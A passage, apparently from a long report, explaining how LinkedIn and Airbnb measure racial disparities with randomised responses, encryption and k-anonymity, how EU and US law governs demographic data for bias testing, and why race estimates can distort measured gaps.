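LinkedIn applies this to members' self-reports, using six racial and ethnic categories and an epsilon of 4.5. Since *e*^4.5 is about 90, the software keeps 90 out of every 95 answers, or 94.74%. It changes the other 5.26%, so each of the five wrong categories has about a 1.05% chance of replacing the member's answer.

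Randomly changing a small share of labels barely affects the data on a large group, but it can badly distort the data on a small one. Suppose 10,000 people answer and 100 of them, or 1%, belong to a group. About 95 of the 100 keep their label, and about 104 of the other 9,900 people receive it by chance. The group now appears to have 199 members, about 2% of the total, but only 48% of them really belong to it.

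An auditor can correct the total because the probabilities are known. If π is the group's true share and λ is the share that appears in the altered data, then on average λ = *p*π + *q*(1 − π), and so

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda - q}{p - q} = \frac{0.0199 - 0.0105}{0.9474 - 0.0105} \approx 0.01.$$

Acceptance rates need the same correction. Suppose hosts accept 84% of the small group's requests and 94% of everyone else's. The people labelled as members would have an acceptance rate of about 89%, so the gap would look about half its real size. To recover the true rate, the auditor corrects the number of accepted members and the total number of members separately, then divides the first by the second.

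The correction is right on average, but individual estimates still vary. With 10,000 answers and 100 group members, the estimate of the group's size would typically be off by about 11. With 1,000 answers and only ten members, it would typically be off by three or four.

The protection also depends on the size of the group. If a group makes up 1% of respondents, someone who sees its label on a person's record can be only 48% sure that the label is true, up from 1% without it. If the group makes up 60% of respondents, they can be 99% sure. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an epsilon of 4.5 would be weak protection on its own. With an epsilon of 1, the software would change about 65% of the answers. LinkedIn chose to keep the data more accurate and rely on encryption for most of the protection.

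### How LinkedIn's two teams share the work

LinkedIn divides each measurement between two teams. The tester, the team responsible for the company's AI principles, holds the race data. The test client, the team whose product is being tested, holds the AI system's scores and the outcomes. The measurement system should prevent either team from seeing a member's identity, race probabilities and outcomes together.

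The tester first prepares six probabilities for each member, one for each racial or ethnic group. These come from BISG, combined with the randomised self-reports of the roughly 6% of members who answered the survey. A probability near 1 could reveal that a record came from the survey, so the tester lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount and adjusts the others.

The teams then have to match their records without showing each other whose they are. They use commutative encryption, in which two layers of encryption give the same result in either order. Raising a number to secret powers works this way. If one team squares 3 and the other raises the result to the fifth power, they get 59,049, and they get the same number if the second team goes first. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the original number. The process has six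 steps:

1. The tester encrypts the member IDs and the race probabilities with separate keys, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team also sends its own list, with the IDs encrypted under its key and the outcomes encrypted in a form that allows addition.
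4. The tester adds its layer to these IDs. Each member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both lists, so the tester can match the rows. It then deletes the IDs.
5. The tester decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the outcomes, which are still encrypted.
6. The product team decrypts the sums and learns the result for each group.

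The fifth step is possible because of additive homomorphic encryption. Anyone can add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without being able to read either result:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(a) \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(b) = \mathrm{Enc}(a+b), \qquad c \odot \mathrm{Enc}(a) = \mathrm{Enc}(ca).$$

In the earlier example, three guests have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 of belonging to group 1, and hosts refused only the last. The tester multiplies the probabilities by ten because the encryption works only on whole numbers. It then calculates an encrypted 14 (8 + 6) for the accepted guests and an encrypted 15 (8 + 6 + 1) for all three. The method can't divide encrypted numbers, so the product team has to divide them after decrypting. To hide the two sums from that team, the tester first multiplies both by a secret random number, such as 37. The product team sees 518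 and 555 and divides them to get 93%, the same rate as without encryption, but does not learn the 14 or the 15.

Encrypted numbers can't be compared or ranked either, so the product team does any sorting before it encrypts. To estimate a result's uncertainty, the tester repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the matched rows.

The keys exist only in the computers' working memory and disappear after each measurement, and the teams also delete all data about individual members. Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that LinkedIn had considered keeping a permanent table of randomised survey answers but rejected it, partly because it would have deliberately recorded a false race for some members.

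### What LinkedIn found

Mistakes in an encrypted calculation are hard to notice because nobody can inspect the intermediate steps. Osoba and colleagues therefore tested the system on synthetic data from 40,000 artificial searches, whose correct results they had chosen in advance. The system's answers were all within 0.0003 of the correct ones. For example, it calculated a gap of 0.3397 between two ranks where the true gap was 0.3400. This is good evidence that the encrypted arithmetic works. The artificial members had random race probabilities, so the test could not show whether the estimates for real members are accurate.

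LinkedIn has published results for two of its AI systems, the first of which ranks members in searches. The test compared members ranked next to each other to see which later proved more relevant to the search. If members of one group often proved more relevant than the people just above them, the system would be ranking that group too low. LinkedIn merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. It found no statistically significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places.

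The second system recommends jobs, and the test measured how well it ranked jobs for members of each of the six groups. All the groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn again classified the bias as low. But every group's score was less than 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the measured members were not typical of the full test data. The measurement left out everyone outside the United States, because BISG works only for people in the country, and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

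Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a lenient test of fairness. When two groups' results are equally precise, the gap between them must be about 40% larger to separate their 95% intervals than to be statistically significant in the usual test. Small groups also have wide intervals, so a system can pass mainly because the auditor has little data on a group. The two results are reassuring about large disparities, but small ones could remain.

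Both teams in these measurements work for LinkedIn. Encryption protects members from a curious or careless employee on one team, but the company controls the software and computers on both sides and could change the code to save the keys. It also still has its members' surnames and locations, so it could recalculate their race probabilities at any time. Meta's system for measuring fairness in advertising uses outside organisations to help collect encrypted survey answers, which makes it harder for one company to make such a change alone.

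### Airbnb's outside partner

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020 to compare the experiences of US users by perceived race, also relies on an outside organisation. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how people at a research partner look at a guest's first name and profile photo and record the race they perceive. Airbnb does not allow the partner to use software for this, because it thinks algorithms that judge race from faces need more scrutiny. Airbnb's early research also suggested that BISG was too inaccurate to measure the gap in acceptance rates precisely.

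An Airbnb data scientist starts by counting each guest's accepted and refused requests. These counts could identify someone if, for example, only one guest has exactly eleven acceptances and one refusal. To prevent this, Airbnb applies a rule called k-anonymity with *k* set to 5, which means at least five guests must share each combination of values in the file. Software does this by averaging some values and deleting unusual records. In a simplified example with *k* set to 2, one guest has one refusal and another has two, so the software gives both a value of 1.5. It deletes the record of the guest with eleven acceptances.

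Airbnb then gives each row a random number. It puts the number, first name and photo into a separate file that only the partner can decrypt, and discards the link between the numbers and the accounts. The partner sends back the numbers with a perceived race for each. Airbnb can now attach a race to each set of counts without knowing whose they are.

If all five guests with the same counts were labelled white, the file would still reveal the label of anyone known to be among them. A second rule, p-sensitivity, requires at least two different labels in every set. When a set has only one, software changes a label at random. Airbnb then removes the row numbers and deletes the finished file after 30 days.

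These rules keep anyone from being certain of a guest's label, but they still allow good guesses. If four of the five guests in a set are labelled Black, someone who knows that a guest is in the set has an 80% chance of guessing that guest's label correctly. Basu and colleagues accepted this risk because their aim was to stop anyone from reliably finding out the perceived race of many users at once. Someone interested in only a few users, they pointed out, could look at their photos. They decided that differential privacy was not the right foundation for this goal, though they might add it later.

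They acknowledged other weaknesses. They rated the likelihood of someone matching profile photos to public ones as high, and thought the attacker would probably be a malicious employee of the partner. They considered it much less likely that an Airbnb insider would alter the software to keep the link between row numbers and accounts, but doing so would expose everyone in the dataset. US users are included unless they opt out, and Airbnb told them this before the launch.

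Anonymity makes the measurements less accurate. Airbnb simulated many possible experiments, at least 1,000 times each, to test whether it could detect a change to the site that reduced the gap between groups. Setting *k* to 5 or 10 increased the smallest change it could reliably detect by up to 20%. Anonymity also made real changes look smaller. With 400,000 requests and a true one-point reduction in the gap, the average estimate was 3.4% too low when *k* was 5 and 11.3% too low when it was 100. Longer experiments made the estimates more precise but did not noticeably reduce this bias.

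Lighthouse's figures show that the gap in booking success rates between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white nearly halved between 2021 and 2023. The 2023 figures, which Airbnb published in December 2024, also show that the rate for guests perceived as Asian or Latino rose from 93.4% to just under 96%, less than about half a percentage point below the rate for guests perceived as white. An earlier Lighthouse analysis found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, which help guests get bookings.

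Since then Airbnb has improved its methods and begun to apply them to other parts of the site. *Core Mondrian* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that divides guests into smaller and smaller sets and averages values within each one. This loses less detail than older tools, which applied the same rounding to a whole column. The program typically keeps 98 to 99% of records, but if a group made up 2% of guests and every deleted record belonged to it, losing 1% of all records would remove half of the group. Bloomston and colleagues warn that careless deletion can bias results for underrepresented groups, and their program limits how many records it can delete.

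Airbnb cannot directly check how much anonymizing records distorts its results by race, because it never holds the original records with race attached. Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse*, instead compare the other columns before and after anonymization. In their small example, the anonymized acceptance counts correlate perfectly with the originals, but the correlation for refusals is only 0.58. An analyst can use a check like this to detect when a file has become too inaccurate to use. Other companies can try the method, since Airbnb has released its code as *Project Lighthouse Anonymize* (Bloomston, 2026).

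### How much noise an audit can tolerate

An auditor can also add noise to group totals instead of to individual answers, which distorts the results much less. Zaccour and colleagues tested this in their simulated audits of the reoffending and health insurance models. They added random noise to each group's counts of right and wrong predictions, with epsilon values from 0.01 to 10. The noise averages 1/epsilon in size, so an epsilon of 0.5 changes each count by about two people and an epsilon of 0.05 changes it by about twenty.

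| People in the audit | Smallest epsilon that gave reliable results |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 0.5 |
| More than 5,000 | 0.05 |

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that auditors can have both strong privacy and reliable results. Their conclusion is convincing for the groups they studied, but those groups were large. The smaller racial group made up about 43% of people in one dataset and 21% in the other. A group that makes up 1% of 5,000 people has only 50 members. If hosts refused five of them, noise of about twenty in that count would make the refusal rate meaningless. Each new release of results also weakens the privacy protection. Ten releases, each with an epsilon of 0.5, add up to an epsilon of 5 in the worst case.

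Small samples can mislead an auditor even without noise. In one simulation, the model was seven percentage points more likely to label Black defendants than white defendants as future reoffenders. The disparity was reversed in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500. Privacy rules that reduce the amount of data can therefore lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about which group the model disadvantages, particularly when the real disparity is modest.

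### Cost and control

These systems are expensive to build. Osoba and colleagues found that testing and debugging were harder than designing the encryption, and cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable program run by a single party. Many faults appeared only when the two sides exchanged data. Basu and colleagues say their approach suits companies with a large impact and substantial resources. Published code may lower the cost for smaller platforms, but they would still need people who can tell whether it works correctly.

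Engineers can reduce the cost, but the question of who controls the audit is harder. The Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* shows this in its account of two expert meetings about a feature that lets people in some US states keep an official ID on their iPhones. Apple wanted to know whether the feature worked less well for some groups. Each phone analysed its own data, so there was no central database of records, and added noise to protect the user. People had to opt in, and Apple kept the data for 90 days.

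The experts approved of several of these choices, but said protecting privacy was not enough to deal with algorithmic bias, or even with all the risks of collecting demographic data. The company still has to decide what fairness means for its product, which groups to compare, and which privacy settings to use. Poor settings can remove much of the protection.

LinkedIn requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each measurement, and it prohibits some measurements altogether. These rules help prevent misuse, such as repeating a count to expose one person. But a company could use the same powers to block a measurement that might embarrass it, and the minimum excludes the smallest groups. LinkedIn also decides whether the software gives the result to the product team or only to the tester, and nothing in the software requires publication.

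An outside organisation, such as a regulator or a data trust of the kind that Andrus and Villeneuve favour, could take over the tester's role, because the encryption doesn't depend on both teams working for the same company. It could then choose the questions and publish the answers. But it could not read the encrypted outcomes, so it would have to rely on the platform to supply complete and accurate records. If the rental platform left out half of the cases in which group B's guests were refused, the calculation would run without error and the three-point gap would disappear. The outside organisation would therefore need the right to inspect a sample of the original booking records, which would not have to include anyone's race.

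## What the law allows

Both a platform and any outside organisation that helps with its audit need legal permission to handle demographic data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these the special categories. Processing includes collecting, inferring and storing.

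Four of the exceptions could help an auditor. The person may give explicit consent or have clearly made the information public. EU or national law may permit the processing for research and statistics, or for reasons of substantial public interest. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, explain that the ban can hinder a company that wants to check whether its system discriminates by accident. Their longer paper, *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, concludes that the ban prevents such checks in many circumstances.

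Consent can lift the ban, but only if people give it freely, and the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on it where one side clearly has more power. A job applicant may fear that leaving the ethnicity question blank will count against them, whatever the employer promises. A guest on a rental site is freer to refuse, as long as the site doesn't make booking depend on an answer. Even with valid consent, the data still has the selection bias of any voluntary survey.

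The ban also applies when a platform estimates a sensitive trait instead of asking about it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that the ban covers data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court applied the ban to records of visits to websites and apps that reveal such traits, regardless of whether the inference is correct or the company wanted to make it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else.

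These cases were not about fairness audits, but they make it hard to argue that an 80% estimate of someone's ethnicity is exempt because it might be wrong. It is less clear whether the ban covers an ordinary list of customers' surnames, since treating such a list as sensitive would bring almost every business under the ban. The ban is much more likely to apply to an auditor who deliberately infers ethnicity from those surnames.

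### The EU's exception for bias testing

Since 27 July 2026, a specific exception in EU law has allowed companies to process special category data to detect and correct bias if they meet a series of conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* created the exception by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The exception relies on the GDPR's provision for substantial public interest, so it does not require consent.

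Article 4a of the AI Act covers the providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only those the Act classes as high-risk, such as systems that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness. Providers develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers use one in their work. A platform that builds its own ranking system is normally both. A job site could use Article 4a to test how it ranks candidates, and a rental site could use it to test the filter that blocks suspicious bookings.

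Journalists and academics who want to audit someone else's system are neither providers nor deployers, so they still need consent or a research exception. Article 4a also covers only bias in AI systems. On the hypothetical rental platform, human hosts make the decisions that produce the three-point gap, so the platform probably could not rely on Article 4a to measure it.

For systems that are not high-risk, and for deployers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, which discussed an earlier version of the exception, argued that lawmakers did not mean it to cover every possible bias, and gave trade union membership as an example. Holstege and colleagues point out that the EU's anti-discrimination directives do not protect trade union membership or political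 opinion, although both are special categories. Testing for ethnic bias has the strongest legal basis, because the directives forbid ethnic discrimination in housing and services as well as at work. They protect religion and sexual orientation mainly at work, so a rental site testing for religious bias would have to rely on the fundamental rights ground.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary", meaning that no less intrusive method would work and the company uses no more data than it needs. Suppose a tenth of the rental platform's booking requests come from group B. A random sample of about 7,700 requests for which the guest's group is known would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, so a platform with ten million guests would struggle to show that it needed everyone's ethnicity. But if only 6% of guests answered, the platform would have to ask about 128,000 to get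 that many replies. It would also need a larger sample to study smaller groups.

Article 4a then sets six conditions, all of which the company must meet:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
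- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- (e) The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The company's records explain why the data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

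*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same conditions into a checklist for companies. The checklist includes whether logs record every access to the data and whether audit records can confirm each deletion.

To show that other data would not work, a company could cite the simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, in which synthetic data consistently understated disparities. Ruling out official statistics would be harder. They were enough for the audit of the Dutch student grant system, so a regulator could ask why the platform had not tried them. The platform's best answer might be that no official statistics exist for its users.

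The duty to delete makes it harder to track a disparity over time. A company could keep each year's group totals, because they identify nobody, and compare them as Airbnb did for 2021 and 2023. But it could not reanalyze the old records with a better method. LinkedIn's practice of deleting its estimates after each test would fit this requirement well.

### Permission without a duty

Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it. The text expressly creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the same regulation postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, a company does not break the AI Act by failing to look for bias,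 although it can still break anti-discrimination law.

Article 4a replaced an earlier exception, Article 10(5), which had the same six conditions but covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but was repealed six days earlier, so it never took effect.

The original 2021 proposal was narrow too. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that it gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data on behalf of the companies that needed them. The proposal also required little more than "appropriate" safeguards, and van Bekkum (2023) asked in a presentation who would decide what was appropriate. The European Parliament's version of May 2023 added specific requirements, including a duty to document why the data were necessary and a ban on passing them to third parties.

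### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

The ban on access by other parties protects people, since each extra copy of their data can leak. But it conflicts with proposals to move audits from companies to independent auditors and trustees, who could be denied access to the data.

The AI Act doesn't define "other parties". Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles data only on a company's instructions is a "processor" and not a "third party". If the AI Act's phrase means the same as "third party", a platform could hire an auditor as its processor, but the auditor would have to follow the platform's instructions about the data. If the phrase covers every other organisation, even storing the data with a cloud provider could breach the Act. The narrower reading seems more workable, but lawmakers didn't use the GDPR's term, and a court could decide that they meant something different.

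A data trust could avoid the question by asking guests for their ethnicity itself. The ban applies to data that a company processes under Article 4a, but a trust that has guests' explicit consent can rely on that consent instead.

Airbnb's American system would be harder to copy in the EU. Its research partner's labels of perceived race would probably be special category data, and the arrangement would be difficult to defend under Article 4a unless the partner counted as a processor. Airbnb would also face the objection that its study concerns hosts' decisions, not an AI system's.

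Secure computation also raises the question of whether one random-looking share of a person's answer is still special category data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. That ruling helps the organisation that receives the share more than it helps the platform, which knows who its users are and is responsible for what it sends.

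Companies can still publish results. Acceptance rates for large groups identify nobody, so the ban on outside access does not apply to them.

Public authorities have stronger powers than private auditors. Under the European Union's regulation, the European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems in very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The office can inspect records, demand explanations and appoint independent auditors. It could check a platform's bias tests, but most platforms are not required to run any.

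The original AI Act let national equality bodies ask companies directly for documents about high-risk systems. These bodies must now ask the national authority that supervises AI products, which has to obtain the documents without undue delay. The European Disability Forum warns in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that these authorities mostly have technical expertise, and may delay or filter requests about discrimination. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

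### Inferring race from faces

The AI Act treats biometric data more strictly than names or addresses. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. A platform that ran software over profile photographs to estimate each guest's race would risk breaking this ban, even if the estimates were for an audit.

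The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The developer of a face recognition system could label a set of test images by ethnicity to check that the system works equally well for every group. A platform might argue that its users' photographs are also a dataset, but it would be labelling them to find out how particular people had been treated, which looks more like categorising individuals than preparing test images. The ban applies only to AI systems, so it would not stop people from judging photographs by eye, as Airbnb's partner does, although the GDPR would still apply to their labels.

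### What regulators and campaigners think

The Commission's November 2025 draft of Article 4a dropped the word "strictly" and required only that the processing be "necessary". Two EU bodies responded in January 2026. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supported a wider exception in principle, because undetected bias could harm more people than the testing would. The two bodies also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could be complete.

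They asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity, limit the exception to serious harms and give examples. The final text restores the word "strictly" and lists the harms that count, and its preamble gives one example, tools that assess applications for public permits. The CCBE, which represents Europe's bars and law societies, had also worried that the draft required companies to follow only the GDPR's "safeguards" instead of all its "provisions" (CCBE, 2026). The final text uses "provisions", so a company that relies on Article 4a must still have an ordinary legal ground for using personal data and tell people what it is doing.

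Europe's equality bodies and human rights institutions broadly endorsed the wider exception. Their joint statement, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) sent to the Dutch Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), distinguishes between auditing a system after its release and looking for bias during development. They thought both uses of the data could be legitimate, but wanted any collection to be tied to concrete duties to prevent discrimination. For most systems, Article 4a allows the collection without imposing any such duty.

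Civil-society groups were more hostile. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, argues that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also describes pseudonymisation as weak protection, because advanced AI tools can re-identify people in coded data. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* adds that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to address discrimination. EDF objects that people with disabilities could supply valuable data, such as recordings of unusual speech, without choice or payment. Article 4a does not exclude children's data, although EDF reports that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts had asked lawmakers to do so.

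The complaint about oversight is the most convincing. A company decides whether it needs the data and writes its own justification, and no authority has to approve either in advance. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing, but an authority first needs a reason to investigate. The fear of mass collection is harder to assess. Most companies have so far avoided collecting data on race and religion, and they may not start because of a permission that has six conditions and doesn't oblige them to collect anything.

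A separate Commission proposal, often called the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. Lawmakers had not adopted it when EDRi's coalition wrote in June 2026. It would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI datasets when removing the data is impossible or disproportionately difficult. It would also change the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for an organisation that cannot identify anyone from it. The equality bodies oppose the new definition because companies could design their systems to escape the law. It could also make it easier for an outside auditor to receive encrypted answers.

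The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has a broader exception in its Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation where this is necessary to review whether groups are treated equally, with the aim of promoting equality. It may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and it must stop processing a person's data if they object in writing. The exception is not limited to AI and does not ban outside access, so the rental platform could use it to measure its hosts' decisions. It is based on the same substantial public interest provision as Article 4a, which suggests that the EU could have chosen a wider exception.

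### American limits on asking

The United States has no general federal ban on processing demographic data. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, notes that federal law does not define sensitive data for general purposes, while several states have their own definitions and rules. California lets residents limit how companies use information such as their ethnicity or religion. Virginia and Colorado require companies to get consent first, and Colorado's rules also cover inferences about these traits. A company that estimates race nationwide therefore has to check each state's law.

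The Privacy Act of 1974, passed partly to prevent a central government database of citizens, binds only federal agencies, not platforms. An agency may collect only information that is relevant and necessary to its purpose, and generally needs a person's written consent to share their record. Exceptions cover statistical research, staff who need the record to do their jobs, and "routine uses" compatible with the original purpose. Gupta and colleagues point out that checking for bias is not an explicit exception and does not fit easily into the existing ones. In a 2018 survey of federal agencies and offices, 47 of 79 respondents named laws against data sharing as a barrier to linking records. A platform therefore can't expect the government to supply the race data it lacks.

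Lenders face the strictest limits on asking people for demographic data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 was meant to prevent discrimination by keeping lenders from knowing applicants' demographic characteristics. Regulation B, which implements it, generally forbids lenders to ask about race, religion or national origin, with mortgages as the main exception. In 2008, the US government's audit office concluded that the limits made it harder to identify lenders that break the law. In 2017, the consumer lending regulator, the CFPB, allowed collection in more cases.

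Regulation B also lets a lender ask about race for a voluntary test of its own compliance. If the test suggests a violation and the lender takes appropriate corrective action, regulators and applicants generally can't use the results against it. But this protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending matched testers to apply for loans. A lender that estimates race with BISG and analyses its existing loan files doesn't qualify, although such an audit would cover all its customers.

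### The retreat from disparate impact

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A neutral rule that harmed one group more than others was lawful only if it met a legitimate business need and no less harmful rule could meet that need as well. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (Executive Order 14281), in line with the colour-blind view of equal treatment. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

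Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender still breaks the law if it uses neutral criteria as proxies for race, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. The law firm adds that the regulator of national banks has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations.

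The CFPB mainly argues that the Act's wording does not support disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted the doctrine in 1971. It adds that regulators of both parties had read the Act this way for decades. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. Even if the rule survives, a borrower could still ask a court to recognise disparate impact under the Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not accept an agency's reading of a statute.

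Other laws still recognise disparate-impact claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act, the law behind Meta's settlement over housing advertisements. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but that would not undo the court's decision. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws of their own. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026 Maryland added protection against policies with discriminatory effects to its housing law.

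These changes give lenders less federal incentive to measure disparities. Under the effects test, a lender that ignored a disparity risked liability for it, so it had a reason to find it before a regulator did. Now an unintended disparity in car loans or credit cards carries much less federal risk. If a lender measures one and does nothing, a plaintiff could present the record as evidence of intent. The Supreme Court held in a 1979 constitutional case that knowing a policy will disadvantage a group is not the same as intending it to, so the record alone might not prove intent, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against creating it.

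Fixing the disparity also carries legal risk. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done better. New Haven cancelled results people had already earned, so a lender that dropped an unfair criterion for future applicants would be in a stronger legal position. Adjusting individual scores by race would put a lender in a weaker position than the city's.

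Lenders that operate nationwide still have reasons to measure disparities, because some of the state laws that apply to them recognise disparate impact. Borrowers also have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a later administration could restore the effects test. Lenders have the least reason to measure if they offer no housing loans and operate only in states whose laws do not recognise disparate impact.

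## Whether estimates are accurate enough

Lenders and platforms that measure racial disparities usually have to rely on estimates of race. Accuracy can mean that these estimates are right about individuals, or that the disparity an auditor calculates from thousands of them is close to the real one. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that tests of BISG have concentrated on whether it classifies people correctly, but a method that classifies people well can still produce a badly wrong estimate of the disparity.

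### One set of records, three different gaps

Suppose a rental platform has 100 guests in each of two areas and knows only which area each guest lives in. Group 1 makes up 80% of the guests in area A and 20% in area B, and everyone else belongs to group 2. Hosts accept 64 guests from area A and 76 from area B. The platform assigns each guest exactly the right probability of belonging to group 1, which is 80% in area A and 20% in area B.

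With fractional counting, every guest counts partly towards each group, and the estimated acceptance rates are

$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{0.8 \times 64 + 0.2 \times 76}{100} = 66.4\%, \qquad \hat\mu_2 = \frac{0.2 \times 64 + 0.8 \times 76}{100} = 73.6\%.$$

The gap is 7.2 percentage points.

With a 50% threshold, the platform labels everyone in area A as group 1 and everyone in area B as group 2. The labels are right for 160 of the 200 guests. The estimated rates for the two groups are the rates for the two areas, 64% and 76%, so the estimated gap is 12 percentage points.

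A third method, regression, fits a straight line showing how acceptance changes with the probability of belonging to group 1. From area B to area A, that probability rises by 60 percentage points and acceptance falls by 12. On the same line, a rise from 0% to 100% would lower acceptance from 80% to 60%, so the estimated gap is 20 points.

Any of these figures could be badly wrong, because the records fit at least two very different situations.

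| What hosts respond to | Group 1 in A | Group 2 in A | Group 1 in B | Group 2 in B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guest's group | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Only the guest's area | 64% | 64% | 76% | 76% | 7.2 points |

In both cases, hosts accept 64% of guests from area A and 76% from area B, and the platform can observe only these rates. If hosts care only about a guest's group, regression gives the correct gap and fractional counting misses almost two thirds of it. If they care only about the area, fractional counting gives the correct gap and regression gives one nearly three times too large. The threshold method gives the wrong gap in both cases. Records on a million more guests with the same acceptance rates would not help the platform tell which case applies.

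### Where the error comes from

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the error of fractional counting in general. Let *G*ⱼ be 1 if a person belongs to group *j* and 0 otherwise, let *Y* be 1 if the person gets the good result, and let *Z* be the facts behind the estimate, such as surname and area. In a large sample, the error in group *j*'s estimated rate approaches

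$$\hat\mu_j - \mu_j \;\to\; -\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(G_j, Y \mid Z)\right]}{\Pr(G_j = 1)}.$$

The covariance is negative when members of the group do worse than other people with the same surname and area. If hosts respond only to group, the covariance for group 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.032 in each area. Half of all guests belong to group 1, so fractional counting overstates the group's acceptance rate by 0.032 / 0.5, or 6.4 points, and understates group 2's rate by the same amount. The estimated gap is therefore 7.2 points, which is 12.8 points below the true gap of 20.

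Fractional counting is therefore least reliable when hosts treat neighbours differently because of their race, which is what many audits are meant to detect. If hosts in both areas favour group 2 over group 1 by *d* points, the true gap is 7.2 + 0.64*d* points.

Better estimates of individuals' race reduce the distortion. If each area were 95% one group instead of 80%, a 20-point difference between neighbours would distort the result by only 3.8 points. But nobody can work out *d* from the estimates, however good they are.

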